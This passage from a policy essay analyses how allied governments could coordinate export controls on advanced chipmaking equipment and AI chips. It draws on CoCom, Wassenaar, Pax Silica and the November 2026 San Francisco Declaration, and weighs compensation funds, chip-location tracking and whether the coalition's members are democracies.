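- Presidents use export controls to answer the crisis of the moment. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington blacklisted six Chinese aerospace organisations.
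- Politicians gain by accusing their opponents of being soft on China, and nobody gains much by arguing for a shorter list.

A former Biden official told them of fighting "every day" to keep the list of restricted technologies short. They think a formal body would make this harder by tempting Washington to use it for more of its foreign policy.

This argument seems right about the pressures, but its remedy seems doubtful. All three pressures come mainly from Washington, and the American control lists grew in 2022, 2023 and 2024 without any formal body. CoCom gave the allies a way to resist, because no item could be added to its list without their consent, and in 1954 they won large cuts to the list. Lind and Mastanduno themselves count the lack of an institution among the coalition's present weaknesses.

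CoCom's veto also let one government block the removal of an item that every other member considered harmless, which was a serious flaw. To avoid this, a new committee could require unanimity to add an item and let each entry lapse after a few years unless all members renewed it. But a single member under Chinese pressure could then end an important control by refusing to renew it.

The objection about choosing sides is harder to answer. American law already forces companies such as ASML to choose, and a committee would at least give their governments a vote. But a government that votes for a control can no longer tell Beijing that Washington gave it no choice, and that excuse may matter more to South Korea than a vote. A low-profile committee with no treaty would help, as it helped France in the 1950s, but modern governments have to publish their export rules, so they couldn't keep the controls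 secret for long.

The case against a formal body is therefore stronger for the wide public regime that Wolf and Weinstein describe than for a small committee that deals only with equipment and memory for advanced chips. The harder problem may be that the United States would have to give up some control over its own exports. A committee with CoCom's veto could have stopped the H200 sales. That veto would give the Netherlands and Japan a good reason to join, since they could be sure that American chip sales would not undercut their own restraint. But an administration that treats chips as something to trade with Beijing would probably refuse to grant it for the same reason.

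### Designs on offer

Governments have several less ambitious designs to choose from, and could combine them:

| Design | Incentive it changes | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Small group of chipmaking countries | Fear that a competitor will take the order | Yes, for machines, since 2023 |
| Matching national lists | The same fear, but only for listed items | Yes, to a limited extent |
| Pax Silica | Fear of losing Chinese minerals | Yes, since 2025, without joint export limits |
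| Compensation fund | Revenue lost by refusing to sell | Apparently not |
| Tracking chips after sale | Profit from smuggling | Only in older forms, such as inspections |

A small group suits the present supply chain best. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could withhold most of the advanced lithography, etching and deposition equipment, and adding South Korea and Taiwan would cover memory and processors. CSIS also lists Germany among the countries that control chokepoints, so it would be a useful member. With so few members, each could watch the others' sales closely. But a member that turned down a Chinese order would still lose the revenue, and Beijing would need to intimidate fewer governments. Taiwan's membership is a particular problem because most governments don't recognise it as a state and might hesitate to sit beside it on a formal committee.

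### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement can't serve as this coalition. Its 42 members change its export control lists by consensus, usually only once a year. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates, kept selling sensitive goods to unstable places, and used the information exchange to gather intelligence. The other members can't expel Russia without its consent, because expulsion also requires consensus.

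Some governments have responded with an informal practice that CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". Like-minded governments agree to control an item, and each adds it to a national list under its own law. No government has to join anything or name China as the target, and firms know that their competitors in the other countries will need a licence too.

Even with matching lists, however, one government can license a sale that another has refused, as is already possible under Wassenaar's own lists. This is a real risk because Japan has not adopted the American presumption that export license applications for China should be denied. Matching lists therefore work best where governments already agree on whom to refuse.

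The EU can't require its members to control exports of chipmaking technology that isn't on the international lists, so the Netherlands makes that decision, and faces pressure from Washington and Beijing, largely alone. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe, despite having ASML, has less bargaining power because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy.

### Pax Silica

The largest new grouping is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. It grew from seven original signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Taiwan attended the launch as a guest (NE Global, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*), and the EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

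On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on definitions of sensitive technology, including components and manufacturing know-how, and of critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks. They called for stronger enforcement of national rules against unwanted access to both, and proposed five working groups.

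The declaration does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation, without automatic trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signatories have no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China. Citing the Financial Times, it said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign within days, but that some EU members worried the American rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. Beijing objected to "exclusive" circles in AI.

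Pax Silica could still help a coalition that restricts exports. China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals, and a government with other sources of magnets has less reason to fear it. Developing those sources will take years and a lot of money. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but could not establish how much the department had spent. That sum is less than a twentieth of what it might cost to compensate ASML for one year without sales to China.

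Signing the declaration doesn't earn a government much trust or protection from Washington either. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that Washington issued its new chip rule on 16 November, the day after the ten governments signed. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the ten, because they might end up in China. Washington may well be right about the smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in American export law.

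### Paying suppliers and tracking chips

A compensation fund would be the most direct way to reduce companies' incentive to sell, because it would pay them not to. No government appears to have created one. The closest substitutes have been Marshall Plan aid, which the United States could threaten to withdraw, and the waivers that let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC keep running their factories in China.

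Such a fund would have to estimate sales that never took place. ASML might claim for a machine that it could have sold to TSMC instead, or one that Beijing would have told its companies not to buy. The company would know much more about those lost sales than the officials paying it. The coalition could avoid this problem by insuring against retaliation instead. If China stopped exporting magnets after a Dutch decision, the fund would pay the affected factories for documented losses, wherever in the coalition they were. It would pay nothing in years without retaliation, and Beijing would gain less by singling out one country.

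The money would need a steady source. Washington's 25 percent share of Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to about $600 million in the best quarter so far, but a fund that depended on it would run out if the coalition stopped those sales.

Tracking chips works against smugglers rather than governments. One method is for a server at a known place to send a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. The method can't locate chips that never reply, and thieves can defeat it by extracting a chip's secret code and answering from somewhere else.

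Governments have tried cruder checks. CoCom let a supplier's staff visit the computers they had sold, and the United States inspected exported supercomputers but fell some 700 inspections behind. An automatic check would avoid that backlog. The defence bill before Congress would make companies track their chips, but if only Nvidia could read the tracking data, the system would repeat CoCom's mistake of asking the seller to report on its own customer. The State Department has also proposed a "Silicon Highway", which would use encrypted records to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

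Tracking a chip can't reveal who is using it. A chip in Malaysia can pass every tracking check while a Chinese laboratory trains a model on it. The American rule of November 2026 therefore requires data centres to investigate their customers, including the customers' indirect owners.

### Whether the coalition is democratic

Some CoCom members were not democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship until 1974, a military junta ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974, and generals took power in Turkey in 1980. All three kept their seats and their vetoes. They were in CoCom because they were in NATO. Their politics hardly affected the embargo because they made little of the technology the Soviet Union wanted.

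The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany supply today's most important equipment, and they could form a coalition made up entirely of democracies. That would no longer be true if the coalition included all the countries where the chips run. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies without competitive national elections, signed the San Francisco Declaration. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would use more than three times as much power as the cooling system at Huawei's Horinger site can handle.

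Denial depends less on a host's form of government than on whether the host keeps Chinese users out. An autocrat can enforce a rule quickly but can also drop it quickly, and no opposition party or free press will report the change. If that happened, the United States could stop sending new chips, but it could not easily recover the chips already installed or any model weights the host had copied.

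The Gulf states' position resembles that of Sweden or Austria more than that of CoCom members such as Norway or Portugal. Sweden and Austria stayed outside CoCom but received easier access to American technology in return for helping to prevent re-exports. The Gulf states could make a similar bargain now, receiving chips in return for inspections but having no vote on what the suppliers withhold. Giving them a vote would make Wolf and Weinstein's wider aims especially hard to pursue, because a regime meant to keep surveillance technology from repressive governments would need the consent of members that might want to buy it.
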